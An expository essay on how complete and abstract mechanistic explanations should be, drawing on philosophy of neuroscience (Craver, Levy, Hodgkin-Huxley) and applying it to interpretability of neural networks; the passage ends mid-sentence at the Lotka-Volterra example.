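# How complete and how abstract a mechanistic explanation should be, and what this means for explaining neural networks

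## Mechanistic explanation and what is special about neural networks

A mechanistic explanation accounts for something a system does by describing the system's parts, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the result. For example, a physiologist can explain how the heart pumps blood by describing its chambers, valves and muscle. Philosophers of science began developing the modern theory of such explanations in the 1990s, largely from cases in biology. They disagree about how much an explanation must include and what justifies leaving the rest out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability face the same questions because they try to explain trained neural networks in this way.

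Neural networks show unusually clearly that a complete description can explain very little. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by making small corrections over many examples. Anyone who has the weights and the rules for combining them with an input can compute every output. That description omits nothing, but a person who reads it learns almost nothing about why the network labels one picture a cat and another a dog. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the full record of a network's computation on one input its "straightforward explanation". Such a record exists for every input and amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output, but they consider it a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

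### Lillicrap and Kording on understanding a network

Before today's language models, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asked what it would mean to understand an artificial network when one already knows its wiring, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole training history. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a few screens of code can define and train an image-recognition network, and that the people who write this code understand it well enough to teach it. After training, these programmers also have every weight, but they still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights.

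Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to compressibility. They think a meaningful understanding needs a compact description, and some tasks have one. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly small set of rules for Go, where the rules left out of any small set still contain a good deal of information about how to play better. Object recognition seems more like Go. People know many particular facts about balloons (they are rubber or foil, often held by children or clowns, and red in a famous song), and no short rule generates them. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed versions were unintelligible.

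Lillicrap and Kording considered whether researchers might one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. It would be useful, they said, if an engineer could use it to write a powerful image recogniser directly, without training. They doubted the usual analogy with physics, where temperature and pressure summarise a gas without tracking its atoms. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime. They advised researchers, including neuroscientists, to study learning rules, architectures and training objectives, and to ask how a brain learns to work before asking how it works.

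The argument is strongest against a compact account of everything a network can do. It is much weaker against a compact account of one thing the network does, since a system full of incompressible knowledge may still handle a particular task in a simple way. Compactness is also not enough for understanding, and Lillicrap and Kording claim only that it is necessary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to follow.

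### Mechanisms, and two questions about them

A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. This is the minimal definition among the many that philosophers have offered, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that it is widely adopted. The phenomenon is the behaviour or capacity that someone wants to explain. It has to be specified first because it determines which parts of a system belong to the mechanism, and those parts are constitutively relevant to the phenomenon. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates why organisation matters by contrasting a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of its grains' masses however they are arranged, with a mantle clock, which stops if its parts are swapped around.

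Writers on neural networks have adopted these ideas with little change. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, starts from a closely related definition by the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005). But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers' help to clarify its concepts.

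A mechanistic explanation can be etiological, describing how something came about, or constitutive, describing how it works. An etiological explanation of why a balloon expanded is that someone heated it. A constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside now move faster on average and together push harder on the walls. For memory, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes between how children develop the ability to recall episodes from their lives and how people encode such memories.

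An etiological explanation of a neural network describes how training produced it, while a constitutive explanation describes how the trained network works. Lillicrap and Kording's advice therefore amounts to replacing the constitutive question with the etiological one. A perfect account of training would explain how a network came to distinguish cats from dogs, but not what the trained network does with a picture. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, interpretability researchers have instead concentrated on describing which mechanisms networks have learned, and there is still much to find out about how and why those mechanisms form. The debate over how much detail an explanation needs mainly concerns constitutive explanations, since an etiological one may need to name only a single cause, as when smoking explains a case of lung cancer.

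### Explanations in the world and explanations on the page

That quarrel stems from a disagreement about what an explanation is. In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, Craver (2014) distinguishes several ordinary uses of the word "explain". We can say that a lecturer or a set of equations explains the action potential, the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron signals. We can also say that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains it, and this would be true even if nobody had ever discovered the ions. Craver calls an explanation in this last sense ontic, meaning that it is a portion of the world's causal structure. An ontic explanation cannot be true or false, abstract or incomplete. It consists of all and only the relevant features of the mechanism. Only texts, models and thoughts can be incomplete, and their worth as explanations depends in part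 on how well they match the actual mechanism. Some phenomena may therefore have explanations too complex for anyone ever to understand.

The rival, epistemic view holds that explanations are representations and should be judged by standards of knowledge. Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, defend it with a dilemma. Defenders of the ontic view describe explanations as particular causes bringing about particular events. But scientists mostly explain kinds of event, using classes and variables, which cannot cause anything. Wright and van Eck conclude that anything concrete enough to be ontic lacks the generality that a scientific explanation needs. They also argue that anyone who compromises by calling an explanation a description constrained by the real structure of the world has already accepted the epistemic view.

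Craver names four ways in which a true model can fail to explain a phenomenon. The model may only describe the phenomenon, only predict it, have gaps, or include irrelevant factors. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 equations for the action potential illustrate the first. They fit the membrane's changing conductance with surprising accuracy but did not explain how the membrane changed. A list of a neural network's weights has only the fourth problem. It gives the network's internal workings in full, but mixes everything relevant to a given behaviour with a great deal that is irrelevant, without indicating which is which.

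On the epistemic view, a list of weights fails more directly, because a reader gains hardly any understanding from it. But Wright and van Eck concede that defenders of their view often cannot say what turns a description into an explanation, which is what one wants to know about the list.

The two views also treat omissions differently. If the explanation is something in the world, a text that omits a relevant detail reports only part of it, however convenient the shorter text may be. If the explanation is the representation itself, omitting detail may be part of what makes it explain. The views therefore disagree about whether more detail makes an explanation better. Interpretability researchers do not divide neatly between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be "ontic", meaning that the entities in them must be real, but also hold that the best explanation depends on the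 reader's concepts and aims. On Wright and van Eck's account, this is an epistemic view with a strict demand for accuracy.

### Abstraction, idealisation, ignorance and falsehood

Explanations depart from the full truth about a system in several ways that people often confuse. Abstraction leaves out details without introducing anything false. For example, it is true that the molecules in a heated balloon push harder on its walls, even though this description omits each molecule's path. Idealisation knowingly introduces something false for a purpose. A physiologist may treat the axon, the long fibre of a neuron, as a perfect cylinder because the simpler description covers many neurons.

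A mechanism sketch, as philosophers call it, is an explanation with gaps that its author doesn't yet know enough to fill. Craver's example is a model in which memory involves encoding, storage and retrieval, proposed by someone with no precise idea of how or where the brain does any of these. Such a sketch is shallow but may be true. As an example of a false model, Craver imagines a lecturer who teaches that black holes inside the cell produce the action potential. Students could learn this model and repeat it in the exam while understanding nothing about neurons.

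Which of these an explanation is can't always be determined from its wording. "Then the memory is retrieved" is a sketch if the writer does not know how retrieval works, but an abstraction if the writer does know and judges that the details make no difference to the question. Likewise, the cylindrical axon is a mistake if the modeller believes that axons really are cylinders.

### The parts of a network

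Networks compute in layers. Each unit in a layer, also called a neuron, takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. In a common version, negative sums become zero:

$$a = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_i$ are the weights, $b$ is the constant, and the result $a$ is the unit's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. Most language models are transformers, a type of network whose layers also contain attention heads. An attention head carries information from earlier words in a text to the position the network is processing. For every input, the head computes how much each earlier word contributes by using its weights to compare the activations at the current position with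 those at the earlier ones.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that they take to represent something, such as a curve in an image. A feature is often a direction in activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers think produces a given behaviour.

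Two kinds of experiment recur throughout this work. In an ablation, the experimenter removes a component's contribution by setting its activity to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input, and checks whether the behaviour gets worse. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter replaces part of the network's activity on one input with the corresponding activity from another. For example, while a language model completes "The capital of France is", the experimenter can replace the activity at one place in the network with the activity recorded there for "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that place carried information about the country.

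### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that sufficiently complex AI systems require the methods of the life sciences. Programmers choose the architecture, but nobody designs the functional organisation, which emerges in training. Their main example is an investigation by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The team generated images that strongly excited particular neurons, sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families, and traced the connections of curve-detecting neurons back to the input. They tested those neurons on natural photographs and artificial shapes to rule out that the neurons responded only to certain curved objects. Finally, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and it responded much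 as the trained one did.

The network uses more than 50,000 parameters to detect curves, and the team could describe in a few sentences how these combine simple edge filters into lines, and lines into curves. The hand-built detector meets Lillicrap and Kording's test for a useful description, though only for one small capacity. InceptionV1 has between five and six million parameters, so the account covers about one per cent of them. In response to the worry about size, Kästner and Crook deny that anyone must explain a network "all the way down" to its parameters. Patterns recur, as when many neurons detect the same shape at different angles, and a fairly abstract description is enough for some purposes.

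Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the same approach as a sequence of strategies that philosophers had found in biology. Decomposition breaks a system into parts or its behaviour into subtasks, localisation assigns the subtasks to parts, and recomposition rebuilds the behaviour from them, as with the hand-set curve detector. In a second example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic broke a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

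Rabiza also considers the objection that a neural network may not be a mechanism at all, because it is a mathematical object that ordinary chips simulate by multiplying matrices, so its "neurons" are not physical parts. Rabiza replies that a functional account can omit the hardware on purpose, and calls such accounts "mechanism sketches". In the terms above, they are abstractions, since the omission does not come from ignorance. Rabiza is more doubtful than Kästner and Crook about scale. In a large network, each component may depend on so many others that dividing the network into parts fails, and accounts of small, local mechanisms may be the best achievable.

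What most separates networks from organisms is access. Kästner and Crook list the advantages: researchers know the architecture, the training data and every weight, they can carry out any experiment they can conceive with complete precision, and they can build networks that are easier to study. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the same contrast with brains. A neuroscientist cannot record every cell in a person's head, or run the same moment again with one cell changed. (For the strongest commercial models, full access belongs to the companies that hold the weights.)

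Neuroscientists can often justify a gap in an explanation because the measurement they would need does not exist. Researchers explaining a neural network can measure a component and alter it to see whether it matters, so they need another reason to leave it out, such as evidence that it makes no difference to the phenomenon, or a purpose that the extra detail would not serve.

An explanation of a neural network can still be a sketch when researchers have recorded every number in a pattern of activity but don't know what the pattern does. Features can't be read directly from the weights, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. Kästner and Crook allow that researchers may also lack the right concepts for what a network has learned.

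## Does more detail always make a better explanation?

Mechanists judge whether an explanation leaves out too much by a standard that comes mainly from Craver's article *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) and his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). In the article, Craver calls a model ideally complete when it includes all the relevant features of the mechanism: its parts, their activities and properties, and their organisation. *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* uses a car to show which parts are relevant. The engine, accelerator and fuel tank belong to the mechanism by which the car speeds up, but the mud-flaps and windscreen wipers do not, even though they are also parts of the car. An ideal explanation would contain all the relevant components and no others.

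Craver does not expect anyone to write an ideally complete explanation. It would be too unwieldy for prediction or control, and people could not keep track of so many interactions. A model can still be pragmatically complete, meaning that it includes enough for the questioner's purposes. Those purposes determine what needs explaining and how much detail is enough. But once someone has specified the phenomenon, whether a given detail is relevant to it is an objective fact.

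Real models fall between an ideally complete description and a phenomenal model, which describes a system's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. Mechanism sketches are near the phenomenal end. Modelers may mark the gaps in a sketch with boxes and question marks, or hide them under what Craver calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "represent". A filler term is harmless when readers can replace it with a process they already understand, as they can with "coding" in DNA. Otherwise it gives an illusion of understanding. All three of these filler terms are common in descriptions of neural networks.

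The ideal is demanding partly because a phenomenon has many aspects to explain. Craver thinks an explanation of a neuron's action potential must account for what triggers it, what prevents it (such as a poison that blocks sodium channels), what alters it, and how it behaves in artificial laboratory conditions. By-products also count as evidence. For example, a tiny amount of charge moves within the membrane when a sodium channel opens. This apparently does nothing for the cell's signalling, but any correct account of the channel must fit it. Two proposed mechanisms may match a healthy neuron equally well but imply different results in such cases.

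Craver defends the demand that explanations describe inner workings on practical grounds, arguing that someone who knows the mechanism can predict the effects of more kinds of change. Daniel Povinelli gave seven chimpanzees a stick and a clear tube containing a peanut, with a trap in the tube's floor. Three learned to push the stick in from the end furthest from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept choosing the far end. They seemed to have learned a rule without understanding why it worked.

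### The Hodgkin-Huxley model

The main test case for this standard is the model of the action potential that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952, after experiments on the giant axon of the squid. At rest, the inside of the axon is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an action potential the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and drops back. Sodium ions flowing in cause the rise, and potassium ions flowing out cause the fall. Hodgkin and Huxley described the total current across the membrane, $I$, as a sum of four currents:

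$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + \bar g_{K}\,n^4\,(V-V_K) + \bar g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-V_{Na}) + \bar g_l\,(V-V_l)$$

Here $V$ is the membrane's voltage, measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge in proportion to its capacitance $C_M$. The other terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leakage of other ions. Each is a conductance multiplied by a driving force. For potassium, $\bar g_K$ is the maximum conductance, and $V_K$ is the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to move. The factor $n^4$ is the fraction of that maximum available at a given moment, and $m^3h$ is the corresponding fraction for sodium. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ range from 0 to 1 and change with voltage and time. When $n$ is one half, only a sixteenth of the maximum potassium conductance is available. The system contains a feedback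 loop because voltage changes the conductances, which change the currents and so the voltage.

Hodgkin and Huxley used this equation to derive the action potential's shape, size, threshold and speed, the period afterwards in which the neuron is harder to excite, and several other features. Their success depended on the expressions for $n$, $m$ and $h$, which they had fitted to measurements and chosen partly for mathematical convenience. They suggested a physical interpretation, that potassium might cross the membrane only where four particles were in position at once. If each had probability $n$ of being there, all four would be there with probability $n^4$. But they warned that the equations' success was no evidence for this mechanism, because quite different equations could have predicted the data equally well.

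Craver therefore counts this part of the model as phenomenal. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk similarly remarked that lookup tables could have replaced the expressions. Hodgkin and Huxley also knew much about ions, currents and membranes, and Craver counts this background knowledge as a mechanism sketch, which partly explains the action potential. Filling in the sketch took decades. At meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists asked anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Later researchers isolated the channel proteins and learned how they open and close. Craver holds that only after these discoveries could scientists explain the action potential rather than just model it.

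### Levy's defence of the omission

Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014), argues that leaving molecular detail out of the Hodgkin-Huxley model is an abstraction that makes the model explain more. Levy separates how a single gate in the membrane opens from how the opening of many gates produces an action potential. Hodgkin and Huxley could say almost nothing about how a gate opens. To explain the combined effect of many gates, they needed only a simple assumption, which Levy calls the discrete gating picture. The membrane contains many gates, each of which admits one kind of ion and is either open or shut. Each gate's chance of being open depends on the voltage and not on the other gates.

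The step from gates to cell relies on the law of large numbers. If each of $N$ gates is independently open with probability $p$, the fraction of gates open has an average of $p$ and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

If each gate is open with probability $p = 1/2$, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the fraction of open gates is 5 percentage points for a hundred gates and 0.05 percentage points for a million. A membrane with very many gates therefore has a smooth and predictable conductance, even though each gate opens and shuts at random. This reasoning doesn't depend on the shape of a gate or what it is made of.

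Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence that ions pass through gates in the membrane. If molecules carried ions across one by one, they should have left an electrical trace, but Hodgkin and Huxley looked for one and did not find it. Warming the axon changed how fast the conductance rose but not its maximum, as one would expect if heat makes gates work faster without adding more of them. Direct confirmation came around 1980, when Sigworth and Neher recorded currents from single sodium channels. The currents jumped up and down in random steps, and the sum of several hundred looked like the current of a whole cell. Sigworth and Neher did not need to know the channel's structure to make these recordings. Levy thinks the recordings gave the 1952 model the confirmation it needed, while Craver thinks the later work on molecules did.

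The 1952 paper offers support to both philosophers. Craver quotes Hodgkin and Huxley's warning that their equations are only an empirical description of the changes in permeability. Levy also quotes the next sentence, where they say that fairly simple permeability changes are "a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of phenomena. They were claiming to explain the action potential, but not the conductance changes. The history supports Levy less well on whether they left out the molecular mechanism deliberately. Hodgkin recalled that they had hoped to find it and gave up when they saw that electrical data could not identify it. Levy replies that their final model had a different aim from the one they began with.

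Levy allows an abstraction to omit facts that nobody yet knows, provided there is reason to think them unnecessary. An explanation that omits an unknown fact is therefore not necessarily defective, and may be an abstraction rather than a sketch. Hodgkin and Huxley, for example, did not know how a gate opened, but they could argue that the answer would not change how the gates' contributions added up.

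For Levy, the important question is whether leaving out the mechanism of gating brings a distinctive explanatory benefit. Levy doubts that it is fruitful to settle the disagreement by saying that Craver has the conductance changes in mind and Levy the action potential, because one can always redescribe what a model was meant to explain after seeing what it explains.

### What the parts of a model must correspond to

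Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned the complaint about phenomenal models into a general rule for explanatory models in cognitive and systems neuroscience, the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement (3M). It requires a model's variables to correspond to parts, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism that produces or underlies the phenomenon. It also requires the dependencies among those variables, which may be mathematical, to correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

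The mapping rule requires every variable in a model to have a counterpart in the mechanism, but it does not require a variable for every part of the mechanism. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) presents the rule as weaker still, requiring only that an explanatory model reveal some details of the mechanism, and restricts it to constitutive explanations. For example, the gas law, $pV=nRT$, can help to explain why a heated balloon popped, but it does not explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in mathematical form.

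The 3M requirement does not settle the dispute over Hodgkin and Huxley. If $n$, $m$ and $h$ are only convenient curves, that part of the model does not meet the requirement. On Levy's reading, $n^4$ stands for the proportion of potassium gates that are open, which is a real property of the membrane and causes the potassium current. On that reading, the model meets the requirement even though it does not describe how the gates work.

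*Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* (2014) raises a different objection, that a psychological model can be complete without mapping onto neurons, as long as it accurately describes the mind's own functional organisation and can explain the phenomena in that domain. Craver accepts that higher-level explanations exist, but holds that functional explanations "invariably" answer fewer what-if questions than explanations that also describe the underlying mechanism.

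### The charge against the mechanists

Remarks like that one led critics to conclude that mechanists think more detail is always better. Kaplan had also written in 2011 that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. Critics took mechanists to believe that a complete model must describe everything about a mechanism, and that adding any detail to an incomplete model improves it. On this view, the best explanation of a neural network's answer would be the full record of the computation, and scientists would make their explanations worse whenever they left out something they knew.

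Levy, Mazviita Chirimuuta, and Robert Batterman with Collin Rice all made versions of this objection in 2014. Batterman and Rice drew on highly simplified models in physics and biology, and Chirimuuta drew on computations that recur in many parts of the nervous system. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such critics see mechanism as "an insistence on detail".

Levy makes the more limited complaint that mechanists have no category for gaps that scientists leave on purpose, and suggests that this is because of their favourite examples. These are clocks, mousetraps and drinks machines, in which the shape and position of the parts matter a great deal. When a gene spreads through a population, by contrast, the organisms are scattered and many of them contribute in much the same way. Biologists describe these organisms in little detail and calculate what happens to the whole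 population. The action potential has both aspects, since each channel is an intricate machine and the total current is the sum of the currents through very many channels.

The critics have sometimes attacked different claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* attributes to Craver the view that more *relevant* detail is better, and to the critics the view that omitting detail can sometimes improve an explanation, or at least make it no worse. In the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies any commitment to "more details the better" and points to the 2006 article, where he admits that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy. His denial is compatible with the claim that more relevant detail is better.

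### Craver and Kaplan's reply

In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Craver and Kaplan reject the idea that every added detail improves an explanation and replace it with a principle about relevant details. The details must be relevant to the phenomenon being explained, which they propose is always a contrast, $P$ rather than some alternative $P'$.

They then define Salmon-completeness, named after Wesley Salmon, whose work on causal explanation in the 1980s did much to inspire the modern mechanists. The Salmon-complete mechanism for $P$ rather than $P'$ is the set of all and only the factors constitutively relevant to that contrast. According to their principle that more relevant details are better, a model with more details from this set has more explanatory force for the contrast than one with fewer, other things being equal.

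Suppose that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the factors relevant to some contrast, and that the system also contains $d$ and $e$. A model describing $a$ and $b$ explains the contrast better than a model describing only $a$, and better than a longer model describing $a$, $d$ and $e$. But the principle is harder to apply when each model omits something the other includes. One can rank a model describing $a$ and $b$ against a model describing only $c$ only by counting factors, and the count depends on how one divides the mechanism into parts. For example, a finer description of $c$ could turn it into three factors.

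The car example shows that which factors are relevant depends on the contrast being explained. To explain why the car sped up rather than holding its speed when the driver pressed the accelerator, one would mention the pedal, the fuel supply, the engine and the connection to the wheels. If the question is why it took eight seconds to reach motorway speed rather than ten, the engine's power and the car's weight are relevant. The presence of fuel is not, because without fuel the car would not have taken ten seconds; it would not have reached that speed at all. If the question is why the car took eight seconds rather than very slightly more, even the mud-flaps may matter, since they add weight and drag.

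Similarly, the parts of an image classifier that respond to fur might help explain why it labels a picture "cat" rather than "lorry", but not why it chooses "cat" rather than "dog". If someone lists the relevant parts without stating the contrast, it is unclear what would count as an omission.

Craver and Kaplan agree that scientists have good reasons to prefer abstract models, which are easier to understand, teach and calculate with, and may apply to many different systems. They class these as non-explanatory virtues because they make a model more useful without making it a better explanation of a particular contrast. Similarly, a map of the underground is easier to read without the streets, but this doesn't show that the streets have no effect on where the tunnels run.

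The reply answers the crude form of the charge, because it gives mechanists a reason to leave out the mud-flaps. It does not answer Levy, who accepts that knowledge of gating mechanisms has explanatory value but thinks that omitting them also has an explanatory benefit. One of his examples is a model that Connor and Stevens published in 1971 for the neurons of gastropods (snails and their relatives). They kept the form of the Hodgkin-Huxley equation and added a second potassium current. Levy counts the fact that the framework applies so widely as part of what Hodgkin and Huxley achieved. Craver and Kaplan can reply that a fact about snails does not help explain why a particular squid axon fired.

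This disagreement is largely the same as the one between ontic and epistemic views of explanation. Philosophers who side with Levy still need an account of how leaving out detail can itself explain something.

### Problems with explaining contrasts

In *Compare and Contrast*, Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel (2021) accept much of the reply but argue that it needs repair. They raise three problems for the proposal that phenomena are contrasts.

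They call one of them the odd ontology problem. Mechanists normally take a phenomenon to be something a system does, such as a car speeding up, and they take the mechanism's working parts to make up that phenomenon. But the car speeding up *rather than holding its speed* is a relation between an actual event and one that never happened, and it is hard to see how pistons and fuel could make up such a relation.

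The multiplication of mechanisms problem arises because anything that happens can be contrasted with indefinitely many alternatives. If each contrast is a separate phenomenon with its own mechanism, a car has one mechanism for speeding up rather than holding its speed, another for taking eight seconds to do so rather than ten, and so on. Biologists who speak of *the* mechanism of the action potential do not seem to mean that there is a separate mechanism for each contrast.

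The ontic completeness problem is about what kind of thing can be complete. Craver and Kaplan define Salmon-completeness as a property of a set of factors in the world. But on Craver's own ontic view, a mechanism in the world has the parts it has, so only descriptions can be incomplete.

The solution is to treat the contrast as part of the question rather than part of the phenomenon. The phenomenon is then just the car's speeding up, which has a single mechanism. An explanation answers a contrastive question about that phenomenon, and is complete when it describes everything in the mechanism that is relevant to the question. Different parts of the same mechanism are relevant to different questions. This keeps what was useful in Craver and Kaplan's definition, since the person asking still determines which facts matter, though the facts themselves don't depend on the question.

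Kohár and Krickel then point out that mechanists lack a method for finding what is relevant to a contrast. The usual experiments alter a part and watch for changes in the whole, or alter what the whole is doing and watch the part. These experiments can show that a part belongs to the mechanism for $P$, but they do not directly show that it bears on $P$ rather than $P'$. Kohár and Krickel propose comparing the mechanism for $P$ with a mechanism for $P'$. They adapt edit distance, a measure from computer science that counts the single changes needed to turn one thing into another. Turning the word "dogged" into "froggy", for example, takes four changes: insert an *f*, change the first *d* to an *r*, change the *e* to a *y*, and delete the final *d*. Two mechanisms are at distance zero when they have the same constituents. Otherwise, the places where they differ indicate what an explanation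 of the contrast should mention.

Comparison works well when there is one obvious alternative, but often there are several. A car that takes ten seconds may have a weaker engine or a heavier load, and which of these is the smaller change depends on what counts as a single edit. The same problem arises in neural networks, where a single edit might alter a weight, a neuron or a whole attention head.

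A contrast also does not determine how far down an explanation should go. The activity of the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, is clearly relevant to spatial memory. The hippocampus consists of neurons, which contain channels, which are made of proteins and ultimately of quarks. If the parts of a relevant part were always relevant too, the principle that more relevant details are better would require every explanation to go down to particle physics. Kohár and Krickel call this the "vertical" version of the objection. They think interactions between quarks obviously do not help to explain spatial memory, and that the difficulty is saying where relevance stops on the way down.

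Whether Hodgkin and Huxley's model needed to include the structure of the channels depends on what one wants to explain. Suppose two channel proteins differ in structure but open at the same voltages, at the same speed and for the same length of time. Swapping one for the other would not turn a firing neuron into a resting one, so the structural difference cannot help explain why the neuron fired rather than stayed at rest. But if a poison fits only one of the proteins, the difference would help explain why the poison silenced one neuron and not another.

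### Showing that nothing is missing

A researcher who has settled the contrast and the level still has to show that the list of parts is complete. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, observes that mechanists say a good explanation includes all the relevant features but do not say how to show that it does. Experiments that disable a part can show that the part matters, but only one part at a time, and only for parts that somebody has thought to test. A mechanic could prove that a car needs its spark plugs, fuel pump and battery without ever noticing that it has an oil pump.

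Baetu proposes using mathematical models to look for what an explanation is missing. The researcher simulates the known parts with the properties and organisation that the explanation gives them. If the simulation reproduces the phenomenon, parts of that kind, arranged in that way, are sufficient to produce it. If it doesn't, the explanation either lacks something or describes some part wrongly. A verbal description or diagram rarely allows such a test, because readers can't tell from it whether a sodium current of a given size would produce a pulse of the right height.

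Hodgkin and Huxley's calculation shows why it matters how a model's numbers are chosen. They fitted their expressions to experiments in which they held the membrane at fixed voltages, then used them to calculate how the voltage would change when it was no longer held fixed. The calculation produced an action potential even though they had not adjusted the expressions to produce one, which was good evidence that the currents they had identified were enough. If they had tuned every number until an action potential appeared, they could have compensated for a missing current without noticing.

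A simulation can also succeed even if the real system works differently. Craver calls a model that shows only how a phenomenon might come about a "how-possibly" model, and Hodgkin and Huxley's moving particles were one. A simulation may run just as well with irrelevant parts in it, and disabling parts one at a time is a better way to find them. Both methods can miss the importance of a backup part, which takes over only when another part fails. It will seem unnecessary in a simulation of normal conditions, and disabling it alone may change nothing, yet it matters to how the system copes with damage.

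The hand-set curve detector in InceptionV1 was a test much like the ones Baetu recommends. It still behaved slightly differently from the trained detector, and those differences are harder to interpret, because leaving out a part and describing one slightly inaccurately can produce the same shortfall.

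## What justifies leaving details out

Mechanists and their critics agree that an explanation may leave out irrelevant details. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell which details are irrelevant. One can read each as a rule to apply to a particular detail, and applying different rules to the same detail sometimes gives different results.

### Fitting the explanation to a general phenomenon

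In *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016), Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini distinguish epistemic from ontic roles of abstraction. Abstraction has an epistemic role when investigators omit a detail because they don't know it, because it would make a model too hard to compute with, or because they are interested in something else. They would put the detail back if they had more knowledge, faster computers or other interests. Abstraction has an ontic role when the phenomenon itself is general, because only an equally general explanation fits it.

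Boone and Piccinini use the example of navigation in rats. A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. No two rats have exactly the same number of these cells or the same connections between them, so a full wiring diagram of one rat's hippocampus would be wrong about every other rat. An explanation of how rats navigate needs to describe the kinds of cells and patterns of connection that navigating rats share. They conclude that even an ideally complete explanation of a general phenomenon is abstract.

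Under this rule, an explanation can leave out whatever differs between instances of the phenomenon. Two neural networks of the same design end up with different weights if they start training from different random weights. An explanation of how such networks detect curves therefore can't list the weights, though an explanation of one particular network could.

The main difficulty with the rule is that the person asking decides how general the phenomenon is, and could omit an awkward detail by describing the phenomenon more broadly. Each step from rats to mammals to animals removes more detail, and rats and ants may share so little that no single mechanism of "animal navigation" remains. The rule also doesn't identify which shared features are relevant. Every navigating rat has kidneys, for example, but the kidneys don't explain how it navigates. Nor does the rule help with a single event,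 such as one network's labelling of one picture.

### Keeping only what makes a difference

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens starts with explanations of single events. The explainer begins with a complete list of the physical influences on an event and derives from it that the event occurs, in a way that follows the direction of causation. The explainer then deletes premises, or replaces them with weaker ones, for as long as what remains still entails that the event occurs. The remaining premises describe the difference-makers and make up the explanation.

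Suppose a rock breaks a window. The full derivation would include the rock's exact mass, speed and path, the structure of the glass, and the moon's slight pull on the rock. The moon's pull can be left out because the other premises alone entail that the window breaks. "The rock weighed 212 grams and hit the pane at 14.3 metres per second" can become "the rock weighed at least 200 grams and hit the pane at 10 metres per second or more", if that is enough to break glass of this kind. Most of the deleted details affect how the window broke, so an explanation of why the cracks ran as they did would have to include them.

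Without a further restriction, the weakening would go too far. A sonic boom can also break a window, so the explainer could replace the premise about the rock with "either a rock or a sonic boom hit the window", which is weaker and still entails the breakage. Strevens blocks this with a cohesion requirement, which says that the different physical processes that would make a premise true must be close neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. This allows a premise to cover rocks of slightly different weights, but not both rocks and sonic booms.

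It is hard to say how similar two cases must be to count as neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Strevens counts aircraft wings of different materials and flexibility as neighbours. Yet he must also deny that two nearly identical rock throws are neighbours when one arrives just after the other has broken a bottle, since otherwise the late throw would count as a cause. These judgments may be right, but they don't obviously follow from a principle in physics.

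Cohesion also counts against some explanations that scientists value. Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to explain why the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall in cycles:

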